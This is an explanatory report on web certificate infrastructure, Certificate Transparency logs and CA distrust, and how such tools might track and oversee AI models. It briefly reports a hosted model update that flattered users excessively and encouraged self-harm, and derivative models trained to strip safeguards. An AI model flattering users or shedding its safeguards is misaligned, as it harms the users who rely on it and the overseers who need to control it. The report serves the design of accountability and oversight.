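# Overseeing millions of deployed AI models with the web's trust tools: public logs, gatekeeping and revocation

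## How browsers decide which websites to trust, and the similar problem with AI models

The web public key infrastructure (web PKI) lets a browser check that it has reached the website named in its address bar and not an impostor. Certificate authorities issue signed documents called certificates to websites, and browser makers decide which authorities their browsers accept. Public logs record the certificates, which can be revoked if there is a problem with them. The system works between strangers. Someone can open an online shop without a browser maker's permission, and customers' browsers can check the connection even if the customers know nothing about the owner.

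AI models now circulate somewhat as websites do. Large numbers of people and companies publish, alter and run them, often without knowing one another, and engineers have begun to propose using the web's trust tools to keep track of the models. Whether this can work depends first on what the tools do on the web, and they do much less than many people think.

### A visit to a bank's website

When a customer types her bank's address into a browser, the request crosses a home router, an internet provider and other networks before it reaches the bank. Anyone who controls a point on that route could answer in the bank's place. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the browser could set up an encrypted connection with the impostor. The browser therefore also has to verify that it is connected to the bank.

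The bank has a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and hands out the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the bank's digital signature, but anyone can check that signature with the public key. The bank's server can therefore prove that it holds the private key, but a thief's server can do the same with the thief's own key pair, so the browser also needs a way to tell which key belongs to the bank. A certificate provides this. It is a signed statement that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website name, and it includes a start date and an end date.

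The signature on the statement comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks who controls a website name. According to the Certificate Transparency project's guide, a CA may ask the applicant to add a random value to the name's entry in the internet's address directory, which only someone who controls the name can do. The CA then copies the name and the applicant's public key into a certificate and signs it. A thief on the network can still intercept the customer's request, but has no certificate that ties the bank's name to a key the thief holds.

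Browser and operating-system makers decide in advance which CAs to trust. Each ships its software with a list of accepted CAs, called the root store. The team that manages the list, together with its rules, is called a root program. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) describes the members as CAs "that have demonstrated why continued trust in them is justified". The bank's server sends its own certificate and those of its issuers, and the browser checks each signature in turn until it reaches a CA on the list. If it doesn't reach one, the customer may see a warning page instead of her bank's site.

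Root programs call for continued good conduct from CAs. If a CA breaks the rules, a root program can stop accepting its certificates, which is called distrust. Google reserves this decision to its "sole discretion". A distrusted CA has little left to sell, because visitors to its customers' websites would see warnings. Neither the bank nor the bank's customer takes part in the decision to distrust a CA.

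Nearly every CA on the list can sign a certificate for any name, which makes each one a single point of failure, as Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* points out. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google. Three Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency (CT), a system in which CAs publish web certificates in append-only logs. These logs are public and accept new entries, but nobody can remove or alter an old entry without detection.

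Before issuing the bank's certificate, the CA sends a draft of it to the logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to adding the entry, usually within 24 hours. The CA attaches these timestamps to the finished certificate, and Chrome and Safari require at least two. During the visit, the browser only checks that the timestamps are there and does not search the logs. Parties called monitors read the logs to find entries that should not be there. If the bank subscribes to a monitor, it will learn of any logged certificate for its name, including one it never requested.

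The log can expose a false certificate, but it does not stop a CA from signing one. A dishonest CA could sign a false certificate without publishing it, but browsers would refuse to accept it. Someone also has to check the log for false certificates. Educated Guesswork predicts that those for famous sites will be found, but that those for small sites could easily go unnoticed, because small sites often do not know which certificates they have requested.

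The remaining danger is that someone steals the bank's private key. The certificate would still be genuine and the log entries in order, but the thief could pose as the bank until the certificate expired. Revocation means declaring a certificate, signature or credential invalid before it expires. The CA cannot alter a certificate whose copies may be anywhere, so it adds the certificate's serial number to a signed list of revoked certificates, as APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains. This information then has to reach every browser.

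For years, some browsers checked with the CA whether each certificate had been revoked, which showed the CA which websites people were visiting. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, shut down its service for these checks (OCSP) in August 2025, mainly for that reason (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Browsers now rely more on their own lists of revoked certificates. Firefox holds a compressed list of every revoked certificate in the CT logs and refreshes it every 12 hours, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025); the list that Google was sending to Chrome at that time contained about 1% of all revocations. If a list misses a revoked certificate, the certificate still expires. Let's Encrypt's certificates have long lasted 90 days, and it is cutting that to 45.

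### What a certificate does not promise

This system establishes only that the key at the other end of the connection belongs to the name in the address bar. Lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describe the guarantee as "you are talking to the owner of the DNS name in the URL", and contrast it with the much broader "this page is safe". In their example, a visitor has a properly encrypted connection to g00gle.com, spelt with two zeros, and the certificate is correct even though the visitor is on the wrong site.

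Criminals get certificates as easily as anyone else. In August 2026 researchers found suspected phishing sites (fakes built to collect passwords) that imitated WhatsApp and Instagram. *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that Let's Encrypt and Google's own CA had issued some of the sites' certificates. Neither CA had necessarily made a mistake, since the applicants presumably did control the domain names they applied for.

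CAs could in principle refuse such customers, but *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* (Aas, 2015) explains why Let's Encrypt thought this was a bad idea. A CA does not see what a website shows from day to day, and the content can change much faster than anyone can issue or revoke a certificate. Applicants rejected by one CA can try another, so the least strict CA determines who can get a certificate. And once every website needs a certificate to function, a CA that judges content becomes a censor, and its mistakes take innocent sites offline. Let's Encrypt still checked applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites for some years, but stopped in January 2019. Browsers warn users about dangerous content through a separate system.

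The public never fully understood the distinction. Browsers used to mark an encrypted connection with a small padlock, but only 11% of participants in Google's 2021 research knew what it meant. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral symbol two years later. iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* attributed the change to that finding and to the padlock's appearance on most phishing sites. People would probably misread a badge for signed AI models in the same way.

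### AI models and the people who run them

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Most of the difficulty in overseeing models concerns who has the file.

Users can reach a hosted model only through a service whose operator keeps the weights. The operator can watch for misuse, shut out a customer or replace the model overnight. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, usually from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face where developers publish models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found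 that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped offering the file.

Open-weight models also trail the best hosted models by only 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

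A derivative model is made by modifying another model through further training, merging, compression or similar changes. This costs far less than building a model from nothing, and people do it for many purposes. Casper and colleagues note that people have trained thousands of derivatives specifically to disable the original models' safeguards. Many people in several countries may modify a model in turn before anyone uses it.

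Derivative models create a technical problem that the web's designers did not face. A digital signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, so if someone changes one weight, the developer's signature no longer matches the file, even though the model may behave just as it did before. A matching signature shows that a file is the original. An investigator examining a dangerous model would want to know whether it was derived from the original, and the lack of a matching signature does not rule that out.

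An agent is software in which a model can act, for instance by running programs, sending messages or buying things. It may use a hosted, open-weight or derivative model, and those who deal with it often cannot tell which. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that responsibility for agents is spread across model developers, the businesses that deploy them, cloud companies and open-source projects, none of which can ensure alone that an agent is safe.

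These people also don't answer to a common authority. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared open-weight AI policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. It found large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Web CAs also work under many governments, but they share a set of baseline rules and all need the approval of the same few browser makers.

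Some of the resulting trouble closely resembles the web's. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) collected cases from the model hubs: attackers passing off their models as the work of well-known organisations, over a hundred instances of malicious software on Hugging Face, and 1,681 leaked access keys that would have let a stranger upload files under somebody else's name. Like the bank's customer, a company that downloads a model in these conditions wants to know that the file comes from the publisher named on it, and would gladly run a program that checked.

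In other cases the comparison with the web fails. On the web, the relying party (the person or software that acts on a certificate and is harmed if it is false) is the visitor, and the visitor's own browser does the checking. A fraudster who runs a derivative model on his own computer is not a relying party, because he already knows what the model is and doesn't want to check it. His victims would like somebody to check it, but they never handle the model, and none of their software controls his access to the file.

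### Provenance, accountability and incident response

Suppose a small insurer's claims-handling AI agent starts sending customers' medical records to an unknown address. The insurer rents the agent from a software firm, which built it on a compressed model from an online hub. An anonymous user had made that model from a large company's open-weight release.

Provenance is a checkable account of who made a model, from what, and how it was changed. Casper and colleagues reduce it to asking "What model is this?" and how it has been modified since its release. The insurer would need the answers to learn whether the fault was in the original model, the compressed version or the firm's own software.

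Accountability concerns who is responsible for the model. On the web, a CA cannot later disown its signature, so a root program can act on it as evidence. In the insurer's case, four parties contributed to the result, including one whose name is unknown, and each can blame another. Even a perfect record of the model's history would not settle how to divide the blame among them.

Incident response means finding a bad model and stopping it. The insurer can switch off its agent within minutes, but other firms may have built on the same compressed model. Someone has to find those firms, warn them and get even the unwilling ones to stop using it.

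Doing one of these jobs well doesn't ensure success at the others. It is public knowledge where gpt-oss-120b came from, but nobody can withdraw it. An operator can withdraw a hosted model in an afternoon, but customers have to take the operator's word for which model they were using.

### The web's parts and their proposed counterparts

People have already suggested AI equivalents for most parts of the web's system. Meiklejohn and colleagues would have publishers sign their models and record the signatures in a public log, so that publishers could spot signatures they had never made. This is close to the web's narrow guarantee, since it concerns where a file came from. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further, proposing an authority to audit high-risk uses of AI, issue a signed certificate for each one that passed, and publish a revocation after a serious incident. This authority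 would vouch for safety, a judgement that Let's Encrypt declined to make about websites.

Recording something in a public log does not make it trustworthy. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that an entry in a Certificate Transparency (CT) log does not guarantee that the certificate is good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines AI with blockchains, lists among common misconceptions the belief that a public record of a model's origins makes the model trustworthy.

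The browser is the part of the web's trust system that is hardest to reproduce for AI models. Almost everyone reaches the web through browsers from a few companies, and these browsers reject bad certificates without users having to understand them. Certificate authorities publish their certificates and follow the rules largely because browsers would otherwise block their customers' websites. In AI, model hubs, cloud companies and the programs that run models each handle some of the traffic, but anyone can avoid them all by copying an open-weight model from one disk to another.

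| On the web | What it does there | Proposed counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Ties a cryptographic key to a website name | A signed model |
| CA | Checks the applicant and signs the certificate | The model's publisher, or an outside evaluator |
| Browser and its root program | Decides which CAs to accept and refuses the rest | Unknown: this is the open question |
| CT log | Lets outsiders discover false certificates | A public log of model signatures |
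| Revocation | Cancels a certificate before its end date | Withdrawal of the model, or of its signature or authorisation |

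## What a public append-only log can and cannot prove

A public log of AI models would have to satisfy people who do not trust the company that runs it. A publisher looking for forged signatures needs to know that the operator has not hidden an entry. A hospital that relied on a record about a model needs to know, after something has gone wrong, that the record has not been altered. Certificate Transparency (CT) logs partly meet these needs with a data structure called a Merkle tree, which lets outsiders check the operator's work without downloading the whole log.

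### A Merkle tree with eight entries

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. CT uses SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that share a hash.

Suppose a log has eight entries, each recording the release of one model. The operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h1 and h2 produce h1-2, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains.

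```
                    root
                /          \
            h1-4            h5-8
           /    \          /    \
        h1-2    h3-4    h5-6    h7-8
        /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
       h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The root depends on every entry. If someone alters entry 3, h3 changes, and so do h3-4, h1-4 and the root. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result as the signed tree head. These few bytes commit the operator to the exact contents and order of the log. Under the Certificate Transparency standard, operators put one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that no one can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

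A customer who has entry 3 and the signed tree head can check that the entry is in the log without seeing the other seven entries. The operator sends her an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes, h4, h1-2 and h5-8. She hashes her entry to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h3-4, combines that with h1-2 to get h1-4, and combines that with h5-8. If the result equals the signed root, the log contains her entry.

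A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, and an auditor kept a copy of its root, the hash of h1-4 and h5-6. Today the operator sends the auditor h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. Hashing h1-4 with h5-6 should give yesterday's root. Hashing h5-6 with h7-8, and then h1-4 with the result, should give today's. If both match, the first six entries are the same as before and in the same order. An operator who had rewritten entry 2 overnight could not find hashes that passed both checks.

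Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of three million models would have fewer than 2^22 (about 4.2 million) entries, so a proof would need at most 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. A consistency proof may need one more hash. Educated Guesswork made nearly the same calculation for Let's Encrypt, which issues over three million certificates a day, so a log of models would be small by the web's standards. Anyone looking for forgeries would still have to check every entry. An operator can offer a search page, but an ordinary log gives it no way to prove that a search has returned every matching entry, according to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*.

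None of this depends on what the entries are about. In *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016) analysed CT mathematically and deliberately gave the entries no meaning. They proved that a dishonest operator cannot produce two different sets of entries for one root, prove that an absent entry is included, or drop an old entry between two roots linked by a valid consistency proof. They also proved that a dishonest monitor cannot produce false proof that an honest operator left out an entry. The first three results need only a hash function without known collisions, and the fourth also needs unforgeable signatures. This part of the web's system would therefore work for models without modification.

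The same paper sets aside several dangers that mathematics cannot address. For example, a monitor may see a false certificate and fail to tell the website's owner, or a certificate authority (CA) may refuse to revoke it. Dowling and colleagues thought contracts would deal with these dangers better than cryptography.

### A promise to log later

CT as the web uses it gives a weaker guarantee than the tree could. If an operator published one tree head a day, a website owner would wait 12 hours on average for an inclusion proof, and an owner whose certificate had just expired would be offline all that time. Website owners were used to getting certificates within seconds, so CT's designers settled for a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is the log operator's signed promise to add the certificate by a deadline. Chrome caps this deadline, called the maximum merge delay, at 24 hours.

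The browser checks only that promise. The second part of Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) argues that this compromise did the most damage, because the original idea didn't require trusting log operators and the deployed system does.

Honest operators sometimes break the promise too. In November 2023, an outage at Cloudflare kept thousands of certificates out of its log beyond the deadline. In August 2023, DigiCert had to close a log after a single bit flipped in one entry, because an operator who corrects a tree after signing its root appears to have tampered with it.

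A dishonest operator can use the promise to hide a certificate. In an omission attack, a CA signs a false certificate for a bank and log operators sign SCTs for it, but nobody adds it to a log. The victim's browser accepts the certificate because it has the SCTs, while the bank's monitor checks every log entry and finds no false certificate. Because of the two-timestamp rule, the attack requires a corrupt CA and two corrupt operators. They can get around the deadline by dating the certificate a few minutes before each use.

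An operator can also show different people different records, which is called a split view. It keeps two trees and shows the victim the one with the false certificate and the bank the one without it. Each tree grows correctly and passes every consistency proof. Neither the victim nor the bank can detect the fraud alone, but if they compared their signed tree heads, the operator's signatures would prove it.

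CT's designers expected browsers to make such comparisons by passing tree heads to one another, which they called gossiping. The 2013 standard's claim that both kinds of cheating would be "promptly and publicly detectable" depended on this. But browsers have no ready way to find and contact each other, the standards body abandoned its draft on gossiping, and no browser ever implemented it. A browser could instead ask the log for an inclusion proof each time it connects to a website, but this would reveal to the log's operator which websites the user visits.

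Google's substitute is SCT auditing. Chrome picks a small random sample of a user's connections and checks with Google whether the logs contain the certificates. According to Educated Guesswork, Chrome by default first looks up the SCT in a form that hides it among others, and uploads the certificate only if Google should have a record of it but doesn't. For users who turn on enhanced protection, Chrome uploads the sampled certificates straight away. Users who turn off Chrome's protection against dangerous sites are excluded from the audit.

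### Finding the guilty party

In September 2026, Treitz and Künnemann published *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, a formal analysis of how much these checks achieve. They wrote the steps that browsers, CAs, log operators and monitors follow as exact rules and gave them to Tamarin, a program that either proves that a property holds in every possible run of a protocol or produces an attack that breaks it. The attacker in their model controls the network and can take over CAs, log operators and monitors, but cannot break the cryptography. The proofs took about five hours of computing in total, and six of them needed some manual help.

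Treitz and Künnemann tested accountability. A browser should accept a certificate only if the CA has checked that its contents are true. If a browser accepts a false one, the evidence has to identify everyone whose rule-breaking caused this, and nobody innocent. If the evidence identifies no one, the certificate must have been true. They point out that an earlier analysis required much less, because finding one guilty party was enough.

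Plain CT passes this test only if both the monitor and the log operators are honest. When only the monitor was honest, Tamarin found the omission attack, in which the corrupt CA's certificate never reaches the monitor, so the monitor blames neither the CA nor the log operator. An honest monitor must also know which certificates are genuine, so in practice it works for the website's owner.

Auditing signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) removes the need to trust log operators. The browser sends the certificate to the monitor, so the monitor sees it even if it was kept out of the log. The certificate authority signed the certificate and the log operators signed the SCTs, so the monitor can use each as evidence against whoever signed it.

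When browsers gossip by sending the tree heads they receive to a monitor, the monitor can prove that a log operator has shown two conflicting versions of its log. But the monitor doesn't receive the certificate, so it can't tell whether the certificate authority did anything wrong, or whether there was a false certificate at all. A malicious operator could even raise a false alarm by making a valid certificate seem to be missing.

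Treitz and Künnemann conclude from this that, in general, the data a protocol makes public determine who can be held responsible. If an entry in a log of models contained only a model's hash and the log operator's timestamp, an investigator could catch a cheating operator but would have no evidence against a dishonest publisher. Holding the publisher responsible would also require its signature on its claims.

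SCT auditing also requires trusting the monitor. In the model, a dishonest monitor could receive a false certificate and ignore it. Treitz and Künnemann sketched a repair in which the monitor gives the browser a signed receipt that the website's owner could later use against the monitor, but nobody has developed this into a full proposal. On the actual web, Google runs the monitor that does the auditing. Google also runs some of the logs and largely decides which logs count, even for other companies' browsers. The lists of logs that browsers accept are almost identical and contain only seven or eight operators. For connections that nobody audits, any two of those operators could still help a corrupt CA.

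Most connections are in that position. If Chrome audits a certificate with probability p, and an attacker shows false certificates to n users who take part in the audits, the chance of catching the attacker is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is, for illustration, one in ten thousand, an attack on 10,000 users has a 63% chance of being caught, an attack on 100 users has a 1% chance, and an attack on one dissident will almost certainly go undetected. An attacker who controls the victim's network might also block the report to Google.

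These weaknesses concern deliberate conspiracies, which are rare. CAs mostly make honest mistakes and log the resulting certificates as usual, and CT works well in those cases without any auditing. For AI models, the auditing would be harder to copy than the Merkle tree, because it depends on a browser with an enormous number of users, whose maker can sample the certificates they encounter. The nearest equivalent would be a popular program for running models that reported some of the files it loaded, which many companies would not accept.

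### Logging before issuing

The web is about to replace the promise with something better, though for a different reason, the size of signatures. Future quantum computers could forge today's signatures, and the signatures designed to resist them are far larger. A current signature can be as short as 64 bytes, while a signature under one of the new standards takes 2,420. A certificate with a CA's signature and two SCTs would then carry three of these, or 7,260 bytes.

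*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that saves this space by merging logging with issuance. The CA keeps its own log and certifies a website by adding an entry to it. The CA then signs the state of the log, so one signature covers a whole batch of entries. Outside organisations called cosigners check that the CA has only added to the log, and they sign its state as well. Some cosigners, called mirrors, also keep a public copy of the contents. The website's certificate consists of the entry's information, an inclusion proof and these shared signatures. Browsers that receive regular updates can do without the signatures, because the browser maker will already have sent them the necessary hashes.

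A certificate without a log entry could not pass the browser's check. Unmitigated Risk's *From Chains to Trees* describes this as the web using a forced upgrade to undo the compromise CT made a decade ago. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) makes the stronger claim that it is impossible to issue a certificate outside a public tree.

According to the technical draft, a CA could add an entry to its log and then keep the public from reading it, for instance by pretending that its server had failed. This gains the CA nothing if browsers require a mirror's signature, because a mirror signs only what it has copied. Google's *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires mirrors' signatures on full-length certificates. If a CA shows different logs to different cosigners, monitors can find the mismatch by comparing what the cosigners signed, and browser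 makers can then revoke the affected entries and probably drop the CA. The system still requires some trust, but in several organisations whose work outsiders can compare.

Under Google's February plan, existing CT log operators start issuing these certificates in the first quarter of 2027, and the scheme opens to more CAs in the third. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* confirmed that the company expected them to be available very early in the new year and said that most other major browsers had announced support. Cloudflare is setting up a CA to issue them and has applied to four root programs (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Apple has also committed to the format, with rules on three cosignatures and a seven-day validity (Ivezic, 2026, *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*).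 The specification is still a draft.

A log of models could start with this arrangement and skip SCTs. Developers spend weeks or months on a large model, and few would mind waiting an hour for an inclusion proof before releasing it. CAs and mirrors may delete entries some time after the certificates expire, because browsers no longer accept them. A log of models couldn't save space this way, because a model file never expires and an investigator may need its record ten years later.

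### Who could tell that an entry is false

Proving that an entry is in the log, and that everyone sees the same log, does not prove that the entry is true. Trillian is Google's software for running such logs, and its *Claimant Model* provides a method for thinking about whether entries are true. The log's designer assigns four roles. A claimant makes a signed claim. A believer relies on it to do something that would be unwise if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true, and an arbiter acts if it isn't. Claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show them to be wrong.

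A certificate authority that issues a web certificate claims to have authority to certify a key for a website name. The browser relies on this claim, and the browser maker settles disputes about it. Only the name's owner can verify the claim, because only the owner knows which certificates it requested. Dowling and colleagues recount a case in which Facebook's security team discovered two certificates for Facebook addresses that broke the company's own rules, and had them revoked within hours. The log made the certificates visible, but people at Facebook had to recognize that something was wrong with them.

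The table applies the four roles to some claims that people might want to log about software and models.

| What the entry claims | Who relies on it | Who could show that it is false | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| This key belongs to this website name | The visitor's browser | The owner of the name | Browser makers |
| This file is publisher P's model | Anyone who downloads it | P | The model hub |
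| This program comes from this source code | Anyone who runs it | Anyone who rebuilds it | No official body |
| The developer trained this model only on the listed data | Customers, regulators | The developer's staff, and sometimes the owners of unlisted data | Unsettled |
| This model is safe | Users and people it affects | Nobody, until the claim names a test | Unsettled |

A publisher is in much the same position as Facebook was, because only the publisher can recognise a signature in the log that it never made. Sigstore, which already logs software signatures, depends on the same check. The check works only if publishers monitor the log, and monitoring on the web has a mixed record. Blauzvern notes in *The Architecture of Accountability* that anyone can check a list of published programs for a name and version number that appears with two different hashes. For models, this would expose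 a publisher that secretly gave one customer a tampered file, provided that the customer's software required a log entry.

Claims about how a program was made are harder to verify, but ordinary software has a good solution for some of them. If a publisher releases the source code and the exact tools it used, anyone can repeat the build and compare the hashes. Sigsum, a project that develops transparency logs, therefore lists "any interested party" as the verifier for such builds.

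An outsider has no practical way to confirm that a developer's list of training data is complete. The data are usually secret, and retraining a large model to check the list can cost many millions of dollars. Even the developer often can't reproduce the same model file, because small differences in the order of calculations change the result. Finding long passages of an unlisted book in the model's answers is good evidence that the list is false, but not finding them proves very little. Blauzvern's example of a log that nobody can check is a public record of what he eats for lunch, kept for his nutritionist, and he puts question marks where the verifier and arbiter should be named. A developer's signed statement about its training data is a little better than that, because employees may talk and copyright owners may sue.

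"This model is safe" fails an earlier requirement, that a claim be falsifiable, because people disagree about which behaviour is unsafe and how much of it is too much. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* gives a similar example, in which a phone company logs a software update and claims, among other things, that it works correctly and has no known attack vectors. The company's own staff can verify the update's hash and version number, but a security company analyses the update to check this claim. No security company could do that if the word "known" were removed from the claim.

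A safety claim about a model would have to be narrowed in the same way. An evaluator could log that on a certain date it gave the model with a certain hash 500 requests for help with a cyberattack, and that the model refused 490. For an open-weight model, anyone with the file and the test could repeat this and expect roughly the same result. For a hosted model, outsiders would need the operator's cooperation and would have to trust that the service was running the model identified in the log. The entry would not cover a derivative model, whose hash is different, or a way around the refusals that somebody discovers the following week. Trillian's documentation warns more generally that confidence in a claim can change sharply as new evidence arrives, and that a believer who stands to lose a lot should wait for verification before acting. A browser can trust first and let others check later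 because one bad connection rarely does serious harm, but a hospital choosing a model to read scans should do its own tests first.

A verifiable claim may still show nothing about conduct. The fake WhatsApp and Instagram sites had valid certificates, and their log entries were accurate. In the claimant model, only the owner of a name can verify such an entry, and here the owner was the criminal who had requested the certificate. WhatsApp could search the logs for names resembling its own and might find the fake site sooner that way, but it would have no false certificate to report and would have to get the site taken down on other grounds.

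Someone who trains a model to write malicious software and signs the model under his own name would be in the same position. His entry would be correct, and every Merkle proof would succeed.

### Blame after the fact

Supporters of logging can reply that even an unverifiable claim is worth recording. A developer that has signed and logged a statement can't withdraw it, reword it or pretend to have made it later. If the claim later turns out to be false, the people it harmed can prove what the developer said and when. Benjamin and colleagues designed their certificates to provide this kind of evidence. One signed state of the log and one inclusion proof are enough to show that a CA issued a given entry, even if the original certificate is gone.

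transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, accepts the argument with a reservation. It compares a log to a shop's security cameras. If a guard watches the screens, he may stop a thief at the door. If nobody does, the recording may still identify the thief, but by then the goods have gone.

For AI, the value of a log entry depends heavily on who signed it. The insurer in the previous section had a claims-handling agent that sent medical records to an unknown address. If the software firm had falsely stated in the log that it tested the compressed model for such behaviour, the insurer's lawyers could use the entry as evidence. Because the firm has an address, assets and other customers, it might have run the test if it had known that the statement would be permanent. A log would be less useful against the anonymous user who compressed the model. It could tie the file to his key,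 but nothing ties the key to a person, so he could abandon it and publish under a new one the same afternoon.

The claim also has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. A developer with competent lawyers will prefer to log a claim like "We tested this model extensively", which would be hard to disprove after almost any disaster. An arbiter could reject such wording, as browser makers reject certificates that lack required information. In the phone company example, the possible arbiters are the company's own security team, a regulator, the technology press and security companies. Of these, only the phone company could directly stop the phones from installing the update. If a model's developer logged a false claim, a newspaper could embarrass the developer and a regulator could perhaps fine it, but neither could make other people's computers reject the model.

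## What the record of distrusted certificate authorities shows about gatekeeping

Browser makers can stop other people's computers from accepting certificates from a certificate authority (CA), which a newspaper or a regulator cannot do. They have distrusted CAs repeatedly since 2011, and the cases show how long exclusion takes and what it depends on.

### Getting onto the list and staying there

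Microsoft, Apple, Mozilla and Google run the four root programs at the top of the web's trust system, according to Mueller's *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (2026), a history of how that system came to be privately run. Many smaller lists of accepted certificate authorities, such as those in versions of Linux, are copies of Mozilla's.

A CA that wants Chrome to accept it applies through the Common CA Database, which several root programs share. The CA submits its root certificates, audit reports and policies, along with test websites that use its certificates. Google's staff check that the application is complete, wait for a public discussion, then review everything again and decide. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) requires the CA to show that its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of accepting it. This test is sensible because even a tiny CA can sign for any website.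 Google sets itself no deadline and "is not obligated to justify any inclusion decision".

Once on the list, a CA must pass a full outside audit at least once a year. Google also requires it to report every breach of the rules, however minor it seems, in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. If another company wants to buy the CA, Google expects 30 days' notice and may demand a new application.

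Google applied these rules strictly to the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional in 2026. Since 15 June, Google has required CAs to keep the root certificates they use for websites separate from other work, such as email and timestamps. On 10 July it told Firmaprofesional that six of its certificates broke this rule. The company's public report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), gives a timeline to the minute and adds a seventh certificate that Google had not listed. In it, the company admits that it had twice confirmed in Google's surveys that it understood the policy and would comply. The company explains that it had a plan for moving to new root certificates, but nobody had tied the plan to Google's deadline. None of the seven had issued a certificate for a website, but Google still refused to accept anything new from that root after 30 September.

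### Distrust with a cut-off date

If Google deleted a CA from Chrome's list, visitors to every site using its certificates would see warnings the same day. To avoid this, Google announces a cutoff date, and Chrome compares it with the earliest Certificate Transparency (CT) log timestamp in each of the CA's certificates. Chrome accepts a certificate until it expires if that timestamp is on or before the cutoff, and shows a full-page warning if it is later. Google removes the CA's root from the list once the last of the older certificates has expired.

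A shop that renewed its certificate a month before the cut-off will see no change at first, and it has until the certificate expires to find another certificate authority.

Every certificate also states its own start date, but the CA writes that date and can lie about it. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)* (2019), found two incidents from 2016 in which CAs backdated certificates to get around a ban on SHA-1, an outdated hash function. Log operators issue the timestamp, so a CA would need their help to falsify it.

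An older Chrome policy, quoted by Serrano and colleagues, compared a dishonest CA to a police officer who covers up a crime, and ruled out any consideration of "collateral damage". Google now uses the cut-off date almost entirely to limit such damage, even though browsers go on relying on the CA's older certificates for months after Google has lost confidence in it. This approach makes sense for a careless CA, but it would be no use against a thief who had the CA's keys, so Google has a faster method for that case.

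### From DigiNotar to eMudhra

Attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in July 2011, and the company did not report the attack. Pinning, a technique in which the browser stores which key or CA a website uses and detects a change, exposed the false certificates. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla all withdrew their trust in DigiNotar within days of one another (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, 2024). The Dutch government investigated DigiNotar, and the company closed.

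Four months before that attack, an intruder used the account of one of Comodo's partners to obtain nine false certificates for sites belonging to Google, Yahoo, Skype and Mozilla. Comodo, then one of the three largest CAs, disclosed the attack and revoked the certificates at once. Browsers continued to trust it, perhaps as much because of its size as because of its honesty, and it still operates under the name Sectigo.

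The DigiNotar affair led to new rules for all CAs. CAs and browser makers had been discussing common standards since 2005 in an association called the CA/Browser Forum, without much effect. In November 2011 the Forum finished its Baseline Requirements, which cover identity checks, key sizes, revocation and audits. Browser makers enforced them by threatening to exclude CAs that did not comply.

In 2016, Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign, a Chinese CA, and from StartCom, a CA that WoSign had bought without telling the root programs. Serrano and colleagues found 17 incidents under WoSign's roots and 11 under StartCom's. In five of the WoSign incidents, the company had issued a false certificate or could have done so. Microsoft did not announce its removal of the two CAs until August 2017, so for most of a year a new certificate from either could work in Microsoft's software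 and fail in Mozilla's.

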